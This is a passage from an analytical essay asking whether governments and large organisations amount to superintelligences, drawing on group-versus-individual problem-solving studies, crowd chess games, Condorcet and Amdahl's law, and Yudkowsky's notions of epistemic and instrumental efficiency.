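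The comparator should also do the same job as the candidate. Yudkowsky argues that we should compare Kasparov's efforts at the chessboard with Deep Blue's, not with those of its programmers, who built it once and could then win game after game by pressing a button. A ministry likewise inherits forms, laws and procedures that earlier officials may have taken decades to work out. If we compare its present staff with an engineer who starts from scratch, we credit them with their predecessors' thinking.

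### One ministry, several verdicts

A made-up case shows how much depends on these choices. A flood ministry has to decide whether to build a barrier at each of 30 sites along a river. There are 2^30 possible plans, slightly more than a billion, and we assume we can rank them all by how well they would work. The ministry puts 400 people on the job for a year. Only 64 plans, including the one it chooses, are at least as good as its choice, so it scores 24 bits out of a possible 30.

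To imitate Legg and Hutter's measure, we add two simpler tasks, a coin-guessing game and a board game. We pretend that the shortest descriptions of the coin game, the board game and the flood problem are 2, 4 and 10 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. Everyone earns 0.9 in the coin game. In the board game, the average person earns 0.5, the ministry and its rival agency earn 0.7, and the best player and humanity earn 0.9. The reward for the flood plan is its number of bits divided by 30.

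| Who does the work | People and time on the flood plan | Plans at least as good | Optimization power | Weighted score on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry | 400 people, 1 year | 64 | 24 bits | 0.2695 |
| An average person | 1 person, 1 week | 1,048,576 | 10 bits | 0.2566 |
| The best person at each task | 1 person, 1 year | 1,024 | 20 bits | 0.2819 |
| The best rival agency | 40 people, 1 year | 16 | 26 bits | 0.2696 |
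| Humanity, through an open competition | 5,000 people, 1 year | 4 | 28 bits | 0.2822 |

The ministry beats the average person and the best engineer on optimization power, but loses to the rival agency and to humanity. It beats only the average person on the three tasks together. It plans for floods better than the best engineer, but the flood problem has so little weight that this lead adds only about 0.0001 to its score, far less than it loses in the board game.

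Efficiency gives stranger results. The ministry achieves 0.06 bits per person-year, the engineer 20 and the average person 520, but that doesn't make the average person the best flood planner. The first few bits take little work, so anyone who stops early has a high ratio. Yudkowsky's partial ordering is more sensible. It ranks the agency above the ministry because the agency found a better plan with a tenth of the staff. The engineer found a worse plan than the ministry but used far fewer resources, so neither ranks above the other.

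We could make the comparison with equal resources. Suppose 400 engineers each work alone on the problem for a year, and the best of their plans scores 23 bits. The ministry's plan scores 24, so working together has only halved the number of plans at least as good, from 128 to 64. That margin is too small to count as "far exceeding" the engineers. A deadline could reverse the result. If the river were going to flood tomorrow, one good engineer might produce a decent plan before the ministry had held its first meeting.

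The most common error in this dispute is probably comparing a large staff with one person without accounting for the difference in resources. For example, no individual could have run the Apollo Program, but that doesn't show whether the organisation that ran it thought well for its size.

The other common error is to change the comparator after seeing the result. When the ministry beats the average person, a sceptic may say that it should have to beat the best engineer, then the best agency, and then everyone on Earth. An admirer can make the same mistake in reverse by going back to the average person whenever the ministry loses to somebody better. This is easy to do without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find them. Governments likewise get little credit for a census or a working postal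 service, though someone had to invent both. Bostrom's collective threshold also moves, but it moves openly and for every candidate, not just when a particular candidate is about to reach it.

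## Checking whether groups outthink their best members

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century, and what they compare a group with matters as much as it did for the flood ministry. A group of five will usually beat one average person simply because it is more likely to contain somebody good at the task. To find out whether people think better together, we have to compare the group with the best of five people who work separately.

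AI Impacts surveyed part of this research, and groups did better than individuals in most of the studies it lists. Gurnee found in 1936 that groups got through mazes faster and with fewer wrong moves. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better at completing limericks and solving crosswords, though not at making crosswords. AI Impacts suggests that groups may do better because one member finds the answer, errors cancel out, members catch each other's mistakes, or each member does the part they are best at. These mechanisms would lead to different results, so we can partly tell them apart.

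### One member who finds the answer

In 1932 Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. Two puzzles involved getting people across a river under restrictions, such as never letting cannibals outnumber missionaries. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of discs. Groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and individuals in 5 of 63, and Shaw suggested that interaction within the groups explained the difference.

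Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose that a group solves a puzzle whenever at least one member could have solved it alone. If each person has a probability p of solving it, the probability that all n members fail is (1 − p)^n, so

$$P(\text{group succeeds}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Three of the 21 individuals (about 14%) solved the husbands puzzle. At that rate, a group of four should succeed 46% of the time without help from discussion.

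| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Prediction if one solver is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

Lorge and Solomon could reject this explanation only for the missionaries puzzle, and an estimate of zero from 21 people is unreliable. They also noticed that two groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none, which suggests that who was in the group mattered a great deal. With only five groups, though, it's also possible that some worked together better.

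The groups did better than predicted on every puzzle, so Lorge and Solomon tried a model in which a puzzle has two stages that different people can solve. In the husbands puzzle, the solver first has to see that the boat should carry only one couple, and the rest is repetitive. If 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither, a group of four succeeds 61% of the time. About 13 of those percentage points come from groups in which nobody could have solved the whole puzzle alone. This division of labour is a real way for a group to outdo its best member, but Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to fit Shaw's results, so they showed only that it could have happened.

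Their statistical test did not look for groups that did worse than predicted, because they did not expect a less able majority to overrule an able member. Davis (1961), in *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving*, found such groups. Davis gave word puzzles to individuals and to groups of four who had never worked together, then combined the individuals' results mathematically into imaginary groups. The imaginary groups beat the real ones on two of the three puzzles, and Davis concluded that talking to each other had held the real groups back.

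In a more recent brain-imaging study, *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, participants solved 73.7% of problems in teams of three and 56.3% alone. The paper warns that this raw comparison is not evidence of group superiority. If all three players had been equally good and their successes independent, at least one of them would have found the answer 92% of the time. That figure is too high if some problems were hard for everybody, but it is far enough above 73.7% to make the teams' 17-point lead look unimpressive.

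### Errors that cancel out and errors that members catch

For numerical estimates, a group can simply take an average. Gordon found in 1924 that group averages beat individual estimates of an object's weight, and that larger groups did better. If individual errors are independent and have a typical size σ, the typical error of the average of n estimates is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If people's guesses are typically wrong by 10 kg, the average of 100 guesses is typically wrong by 1 kg. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If everyone guesses 5 kg too high because the object looks heavy, the average will also be about 5 kg too high, however many people we ask, and one person with a good set of scales will be more accurate than the crowd.

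For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is a majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if an odd number of voters n judge independently, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

$$P(\text{majority is right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The chance that a majority is right is the sum of the probabilities of every result in which more than half the voters are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same groups are right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time, so adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

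People often cite Condorcet's result in favour of large assemblies, but it assumes that no member is much better than the others. Suppose one member of a committee of 11 is right 90% of the time and the rest 60%. The majority will be right about 81% of the time, which is much better than a typical member but worse than letting the expert decide.

Groups can avoid this problem when the expert can prove the answer to everyone else. In the Wason selection task, for example, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4, but the right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, only 10–20%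 of individuals get this right, compared with around 70% of groups. Even if the individual rate were 20%, a group of five would include someone who could solve it alone only 67% of the time. So groups seem to rarely overrule a member who has the answer, and some may find it through discussion when nobody had it at the start.

Shaw's study also gives some evidence that groups check errors. Nobody solved the last two problems, but most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) measured error checking separately from finding the right answer. They compared groups of four with four independent individuals on problems that required working out a hidden rule. The groups were as good as the best individual at avoiding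 hypotheses that the evidence had already ruled out, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct rule.

### Groups that beat the best individual

Some groups do outperform the best individuals. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, people had to work out which letter stood for which number. They proposed an equation in letters, such as A + D, received the answer in letters, and then guessed part of the code. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone, and used more complex equations. Pairs did no better than the better of two individuals, as The Psychologist reported. *Collective Cognition in Humans* (Clément, Krause and colleagues, 2013) found that groups also outperformed their best members at reconstructing a public announcement they had just heard. This makes sense,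 because people who miss different words can fill in one another's gaps.

The gains levelled off quickly, however. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three at the letters problems. Taylor and Faust had found a similar pattern in 1952 with twenty questions, where groups beat individuals but groups of four did not beat pairs. If one good member were enough, the larger groups should have had a clear advantage. If each person had a 30% chance of success, a pair would succeed 51% of the time and a group of four 76%. Something must have cancelled most of that advantage, and the groups of four also used twice as many people as the pairs.

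### Whether groups have a general intelligence of their own

A government does many kinds of task, so it is useful to know whether a group that is good at one is usually good at others. Individuals who are good at one kind of task usually are good at others, and psychologists summarise this with a statistical factor called g. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for an equivalent in groups and called it c.

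The researchers tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, then played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor explained 43% of the variation in scores, within the 30–50% range typical of individual intelligence tests, and the next factor explained only 18%. A group's score on the first factor, called c, also predicted its success at draughts, with a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results.

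The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Across both studies, c correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the cleverest member. It correlated more strongly with how well members read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because the women did better on the eyes test.

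Later work by the same researchers supports the finding. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* found that one factor explained 49% of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41% among groups that communicated only by text, which is closer to how a bureaucracy works. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people and found that the factor explained 44% of the variation on average.

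Other researchers have had much less success reproducing the factor. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and affiliated researchers had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. They estimated that about 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect the relationships they were looking for. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, argued that group intelligence comes from the members' IQ, which explained about 80% of the differences between groups in their data. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also notes that the eyes test may not separate people well, because many score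 near the top.

The split between affiliated and independent teams is a good reason not to rely on c yet, but the independent studies were mostly small, so they don't show that c is an illusion. Even if Woolley and colleagues are right, their result is less relevant to superintelligence than it first seems, because they compared groups with other groups. A group could have the highest c in the sample and still do worse on every task than its cleverest member would have done alone.

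### What limits a group

A group can have all the facts it needs and still get the answer wrong. Imagine a panel of three choosing between two candidates, Anna and Ben. Anna has six strengths and Ben has four. Every panellist knows all of Ben's strengths but only two of Anna's, and each knows a different two. Every panellist therefore prefers Ben by four to two. If they vote without discussion, Ben wins unanimously, although together they know enough to see that Anna is better.

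Group discussion often fails to bring together what members know separately. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of students choose among imaginary candidates for student president, with information about the candidates divided among the members. Most groups failed to choose the best candidate, because members tended to talk about what they all already knew. Ministries have the same problem on a larger scale if each department knows something that the others would never think to ask about.

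Communication also takes time. Five people can form 10 pairs, while 500 can form 124,750. Organisations use hierarchies so that not everybody has to talk to everybody else, but then a fact may have to pass through several managers before it reaches someone who can use it. More people can be a handicap even when they don't interact. *The more the merrier* found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right.

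Some work cannot be split up at all. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who thought and typed ten times faster would find it about ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, n workers can speed it up by a factor of at most

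$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

If 10% of the work in a project has to be done in sequence, a thousand people can finish it at most 9.9 times as fast as one person, and even a million people can't finish it 10 times as fast.

People can instead work one after another, each improving on the last person's work, as officials do when they revise old regulations. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared this method with choosing the best of several independent solutions. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

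Members of the *Superintelligence 5* reading group argued about whether science as a whole has run into limits like these. One had counted significant advances using four different lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The member blamed organisation, since researchers can read only so many papers and most new work goes unnoticed. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that after publishing a simple experiment, they found that each later one had to be far more complicated. That member also doubted that science would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Both explanations fit the count, so it is poor evidence that large collectives think badly, though it is better evidence that we can't estimate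 a collective's ability by multiplying one member's ability by the headcount.

### One chess champion against thousands

In 1999 Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team voted on each move and played the most popular suggestion, even if it had no majority. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and later wrote that no other game had taken him so much effort.

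With so many voters, somebody probably suggested an excellent move at almost every turn. But the others had to recognise it, and a chess move may not prove good until a dozen moves later. Voters can also choose a move that fits one plan on Monday and a move that fits a different plan on Tuesday, much as Pettit's political party voted for a budget that didn't add up.

Crowds have sometimes done better since. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, drew with a team of about 143,000 after six and a half weeks. They played a variant with a shuffled back row, which makes memorised openings less useful. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* (TarjeiJS) quotes Carlsen as saying that the crowd played "very, very sound chess", if not the most enterprising kind. *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* (Paul) reports that the former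 champion Viswanathan Anand beat around 70,000 people in 2024, and that Carlsen had drawn with an online crowd at the age of 11 and beaten a Norwegian one in 2014. Across these five games, the crowd drew twice and lost three times.

The games show how the crowd compares with the best human, but not whether it played worse than its own best player, since none of the champions was a member of the crowd. Even with days to think and a huge advantage in numbers, the crowd at most equaled one person, and a superintelligence would have to be far better than that.

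### Teams whose members are copies

An AI company can run as many copies of its best model as its computers can handle, while a state can't copy its best engineer. If a company sets 10,000 AI agents to work on one mathematical problem for 100 hours, they work a million hours in total, which would take a single agent more than a century without a break.

Even if the team found a proof, we would not know how much the agents gained by working together. To find out, we would have to give the same amount of computing to agents working separately and compare the results, much as Davis compared real groups with imaginary ones.

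Mathematics suits such a team because a computer can check each proof, so the team does not need a majority to recognise the right answer. If each of 10,000 agents had only a 0.05% chance of finding a proof, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. But copies of one model may not be independent. If they all fail on the same problems, adding more copies does not help. Voting also depends on independence. A majority of 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right 98% of the time, but 101 copies that always agree are right only 60% of the time.

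Combining different models works well in practice. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey points to ensemble methods, which combine several models' somewhat independent answers through a vote that gives more weight to the more confident models. The winners of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, used such methods. Voting would help identical copies much less, unless something made them approach the problem differently.

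Copying lets a collective add able members faster than hiring would, but it also repeats one member's faults throughout the team, so copies may be poor at checking one another. In Shaw's groups, the person who rejected a wrong suggestion was usually not the one who had made it, but a copy with the same blind spot as its teammate may approve the mistake. A proof checker protects a mathematical project against this because it works differently from the agents, but a team writing policy advice has nothing equivalent.

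### From a group of five to a state

We cannot safely assume from these results that the gains keep growing in a government with hundreds of thousands of staff, or that they stop at three people. In the letters experiment, everyone worked on a single small problem, whereas a state has millions of problems and can give each one to a different team. AI Impacts gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. The extra capacity is useful, but it does not improve any patient's treatment.

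Most experimental groups also consist of students who have just met and will separate within hours. A 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues, included in AI Impacts' survey, found that groups who had worked together before were better at detecting lies than newly formed ones. Officials may work together for decades, and a state can choose its experts and give them authority instead of letting everyone vote. But officials may also have careers to protect and rival departments to fight, pressures that students solving a river-crossing puzzle don't face.

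The experiments are most useful for predicting which problems a state is likely to think about well. We should expect it to do better when people can prove that an answer is right, as in breaking a code or finding a fault in an engine, than when experts will still disagree ten years later, as with many economic reforms. But we can't use the experiments to estimate how large the advantage is. AI Impacts lists as an open question whether large organisations do much better than a single human on any measure.

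A government could test whether a department outthinks its best members by giving it a set of forecasting questions, and giving the same questions, files and deadline to ten of its best analysts, each working alone. The government would have to choose the analysts by their earlier records, since picking the winner afterwards would reward luck. If the department's forecasts were only as good as the best analyst's, its size would be increasing its output but not improving its judgement.

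## Scoring a government property by property

A government can be excellent at running a census and very slow to make decisions, so a single verdict on its intelligence leaves out most of what we want to know. A superintelligence should have several properties, and the easiest one for an institution to have is capabilities that humans lack on their own. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligences because they have such capabilities.

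In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online wiki Arbital, Yudkowsky goes through the properties one at a time and asks which of them companies have. Companies can reason about any subject, understand their strategic position, and predict and deceive people, because their human staff can. Governments get these abilities the same way, so only the properties that individual humans lack help decide whether a government counts as a superintelligence.

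### How a government differs from a company

A company has to persuade customers or investors to pay for its projects, while a government can tax people and fund work that earns nothing for years. It can also use lawful force to take land, conscript workers and forbid competition. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that the US and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. They would never let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, and they might restrain one that threatened to become a rival. These powers give a government more optimization power but don't make it better at thinking.

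Governments also tend to outlast companies. The average company lasts 40 to 50 years, while many states have lasted for centuries and accumulated laws, records and experience. But an institution can lose abilities even as it survives. According to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, NASA now has about 14,000 civil servants, the fewest since before President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in 1961.

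Finally, a ministry's survival is weaker evidence of good thinking than a company's, because governments face weaker tests. A company that loses money every year eventually closes, and investors revise their opinion of it daily. A government that wastes money can borrow or raise taxes. Voters can remove its ministers, but only every few years, and they must judge hundreds of policies with one vote.

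### Work that splits into parts

Yudkowsky rates companies as strongly superhuman at work that thousands of people can do in parallel. Boeing's best airliner is far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. Governments have done even larger jobs of this kind, such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which are the best evidence in their favour.

Info Nexus' *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the bomb at $2 billion over six years, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. The six years start in August 1939, when Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might build such a weapon. Nobody had then run a nuclear reactor or discovered plutonium. By August 1945 the project had run reactors and produced plutonium on an industrial scale, and had built two kinds of bomb.

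Sources differ on the size of the Manhattan Project's workforce because some count workers at the project's peak and others count everyone who ever worked on it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the peak at about 130,000 people and compares the project's plant and payroll to those of the American car industry. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues on his blog, Restricted Data (2013), that the usual peak figure of 125,000 is misleading, because people who ask how many workers it took to make the bomb want to know the total. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives that total as more than 500,000.

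Apollo was larger still. According to SpaceNexus' *Ignition vs Apollo*, it cost about $25.8 billion at the time, or roughly $280 billion in 2026 dollars, and employed 400,000 people, including contractors. When Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, the United States had put one person in space, for about 15 minutes. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon eight years and two months later, the first of twelve people to walk there.

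No individual could have carried out Apollo or the Manhattan Project, partly because no individual lives long enough. If Apollo employed 200,000 people on average for eight years, it used 1.6 million years of work, or about 40,000 working lives. The Manhattan Project also used money to avoid difficult choices. Its leaders didn't know which way of enriching uranium would work, so they built plants for several and developed a plutonium bomb as well. This was sensible in wartime, but it shows how much a state can achieve without knowing which method is best.

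These two projects are also famous because they worked. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares them with the energy research that the American government funded after the energy crises of the 1970s, which people generally consider less successful. The same government ran all three, so the ability to organise huge projects cannot be enough to make them succeed. One likely reason is that the government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, while new energy technology had to suit millions of households and firms with different needs.

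### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explains why a central authority has difficulty serving so many different people. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this morning or which ship is about to leave half empty. Nearly everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and society benefits from it only if those people make, or help make, the relevant decisions. By the time a planning office had collected it all, much of it would be out of date.

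Hayek's argument has little force against the Apollo programme. The laws of physics are the same in Texas and Florida, so a government can gather experts who know them, and Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. His argument is much stronger against a government that tries to set the price of every loaf of bread. A government can avoid the problem by leaving such decisions to local officials or markets, but then the people who do the thinking are no longer at the centre, and with markets most of them are outside the government.

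Size may also make organizations less efficient. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee falls as companies grow, which West blames on bureaucracy. Ministries don't try to make a profit, so we can't use this finding to estimate how well they scale. Larger firms can also make more profit in total while making less per employee. A company of 10,000 people that makes $40,000 per employee makes eight times as much profit as a company of 1,000 that makes $50,000 per employee.

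The decline can also have harmless causes. When a talented person who runs a business alone hires a delivery driver, profit per head will probably fall even though the business has improved. The same research found that cities become more productive per person as they grow, so people in large groups do not always hinder each other's work.

### Work that has to fit in one head

Yudkowsky's example of work that can't be divided among people is a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best professionals. The company could find its strongest player and play about as well as that person, but probably not much better, so it would lose to the world champion. A government could search its whole population and might even find the champion, but it would still play like one excellent human. Kasparov beat a team of thousands at chess, which suggests that help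 from everybody else would not add much.

Katja Grace, the AI researcher who wrote the *Superintelligence 5* notes, describes the same limit in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an AI Impacts essay on whether AI threatens human survival. Suppose we rate mathematical problems by difficulty, and several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem. Then human society as a whole can't solve one either. An AI that could would be only slightly better than the best human, yet it would also surpass society as a whole. This argument holds only for problems that nobody can break down into easier ones. A state with enough mathematicians might solve many level 10 problems by turning each into a hundred level 8 problems.

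Yudkowsky thinks that large-scale strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner. He thinks companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive. He offers no measurements, so this is only an informed opinion. It is plausible for diplomacy, where a concession to one country has to fit with a threat to another and somebody has to keep the whole plan in mind. It is less plausible for vaccination, where the strategy is fairly simple and most of the difficulty is in reaching millions of people.

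### Speed

Adding people to a group does not make any of them think faster. According to AISafety.info, for example, no number of people working together could play great chess at one second per move. Grace notes in *Superintelligence 5* that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly even compared with their own members. An official may take an afternoon to work out what to do and then wait a year for permission.

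The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain why government programmes so often stall. In a book published in 1973, they studied a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, and counted 70 separate agreements that it needed. If each agreement has a probability p of going through, and the decisions are independent, then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ agreements go through}) = p^n$$

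If each approval has a 99% chance of being granted, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.99^70, or about 49%. At 95% each, it is about 3%. On these figures, a programme that nearly everyone supports will probably fail.

Governments do achieve things, so something must be wrong with the model. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. The political scientist Elinor Bowen had already pointed out that officials can try again after a refusal, bundle several approvals into one, or build momentum so that each agreement makes the next more likely. If each request has a 95% chance of approval, letting officials ask a second time raises that chance to 99.75%, and raises the chance of getting all 70 approvals from 3% to 84%.

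Persistence takes time, however. If each request takes a week and officials have to make them one after another, 70 approvals take 70 weeks even if nobody refuses. The number of approvals therefore explains well why governments are slow, but it gives little reason to expect them to fail. A government in a hurry can remove many of the approvals, as one probably did for the atomic bomb. This brings its speed closer to that of the person in charge, but cannot make it faster than that person.

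### Estimates with a predictable error

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes two properties that Yudkowsky expects almost any superintelligence to have. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you should never be able to tell in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you could work that out, the superintelligence could too, and it would already have lowered its estimate.

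The nearest thing we have today is the price of a heavily traded share. Prices are often wrong, but nobody can reliably predict which large American companies will rise or fall by 10% over the next month. This doesn't make the companies themselves efficient. Their managers can make mistakes everybody can predict, and the share price will reflect those mistakes.

Governments fail this test in at least one important area. Hufschmidt and Gerin report in *Systematic Errors in Cost Estimates for Public Investment Projects* that specialists generally agree that public projects typically cost more than originally estimated. Suppose a ministry's bridges cost 30% more than estimated on average. An outsider who knows nothing about bridges could then make more accurate estimates than the ministry's engineers by adding 30% to each of theirs.

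Hufschmidt and Gerin warn that the specialists' view rested on fragmentary evidence, often from superficial comparisons of documents. Some low estimates may also be deliberate, since officials who want a bridge approved have a reason to make it look cheap. In that case somebody in the ministry knows better, but outsiders can still predict that the official estimate is too low.

A commenter under the entry argues that superintelligences must be efficient at every task. The commenter assumes that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about, and that it could predict its own errors better than humans can. It would therefore already have corrected any error that humans could predict. The first assumption can fail for a government, whose estimates may stay too low even after auditors point out that they always are.

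Yudkowsky allows one exception for companies. A few run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, and the odds serve as a forecast. With enough money and participants, such a market might be efficient on a narrow set of questions. He suspects that most companies avoid them because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. Ministers would probably dislike them for the same reason, but a government could still run one.

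### Plans that an outsider can improve

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can never think of a strategy that would serve the agent's preferences better. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, so a player who thinks one of its moves looks silly should conclude that they have missed something.

We have good reason not to trust companies in this way. A company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had considered a mistake for years. They could not make money by correcting the mistake themselves, so it continued. Yudkowsky adds that if any company were instrumentally efficient, we could get the best nuclear power plant that humans can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

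A government is harder to test, because people who call a policy stupid may disagree with its aims. We have to find a better way to achieve something the government itself wanted. NASA may be an example. The Planetary Society reports that about one in five NASA employees left in 2025, when the American government was paying federal workers to resign. NASA's administrator has since launched a drive to recruit thousands of skilled engineers from industry on two-year contracts. If the government wanted experienced engineers, it could have kept more of the ones it had. A defender could answer that it wanted different engineers or a more flexible workforce, but we would never have to consider such excuses for an efficient agent.

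*Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, attributes such differences to a lack of unity. In an organisation, different people gather beliefs, consider the options and act, whereas an individual does all three. Yudkowsky gives the example of an executive who passes up a profit for the company for fear of personal legal trouble. Officials may likewise choose a bad policy that nobody will blame them for over a good one that might end their career.

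One commenter on Arbital argues that efficiency is the wrong test, because most claims about superintelligence concern systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and nothing special happens when a system becomes smarter in every way. The reply is that we should expect efficiency from enough cognitive power, and that it clearly separates important superintelligences from much weaker things such as companies.

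The commenter is right that failing the test proves less than it seems to. Every human fails it too, so a government could fail it and still be much smarter than any human. But to pass the test and count as superintelligent in the strictest sense, a government would need policies so good that ordinary citizens couldn't think of better ones, judged by the government's own standards.

### Strategies no human could foresee

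We usually can't predict the exact moves of someone much better than us at a game. Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if it might also win by a strategy we could not have thought of. In the strong form of this property, we wouldn't recognise the strategy as a winning one even if somebody described it in advance, because it depends on facts we don't know. Yudkowsky says companies generally lack this property because they consist of humans, and other humans can usually work out what they might do. He makes an exception for companies whose researchers know something about their field that nobody outside knows.

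The Manhattan Project comes close to this exception. Its scientists knew things about nuclear fission that the public did not, and the news of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 astonished Americans, mostly because the project had been secret. The physicist Leo Szilard had described the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction before the project began. On 12 August, the government released the Smyth Report, a general technical account of the bomb for the public. A strategy that a government can explain in a public report is not beyond human understanding, even if it took half a million people to carry it out.

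### Improving its own thinking

Benthall argues that organisations already do what Good expected of machines, which is to use their intelligence to become more intelligent. Managers do this when they reorganise their own department. Programmers do it when they improve their bug-tracking software, because they can then fix everything else faster. Organisations can also raise money, buy computers and pay for AI research. Weyl's example in the Harvard Gazette is Japan's Kaizen system, in which workers at every level keep making small improvements to how they work.

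Benthall suggests that one could call the expansion of global capitalism a "corporate singularity", meaning runaway growth in the power of companies. He worries less about future machines than about existing organisations that compete for computing power and may not be friendly to humans. His critics reply that the gains from self-improvement have been limited so far. Grace notes that the usual arguments for an intelligence explosion never mention software, so anyone who expects one from AI but not from organisations has to explain the difference.

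Benthall's critics argue that organisations are limited in how far they can improve their own intelligence. A company can change its rules, tools and structure, but most of its thinking takes place in human brains, which it can't rewrite. Yudkowsky says that when companies try to improve how they think, they are more likely to end up with extra bureaucracy than with better executives. AI Impacts notes that we can't easily separate a person into cognitive modules. A ministry can combine one analyst's memory with another's gift for statistics only by having the two talk to each other. Another critic argues that if organisations could easily become much more powerful, the ambitious ones would have done so already.

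Benthall answered that organisations think with computers as well as brains, so the size of a human skull does not limit them. A critic replied that Google's data centres had little agency, and that the people who ran them made the decisions. This was a good reply at the time, in the early 2010s.

Both sides accept that a feedback loop exists, so what matters is how strong it is. In AI Impacts, Grace warns that finding a feedback loop is not enough to predict an explosion, since technology has long helped people to improve technology. Suppose that the first round of improvement raises an organisation's ability by g, and that each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed

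$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

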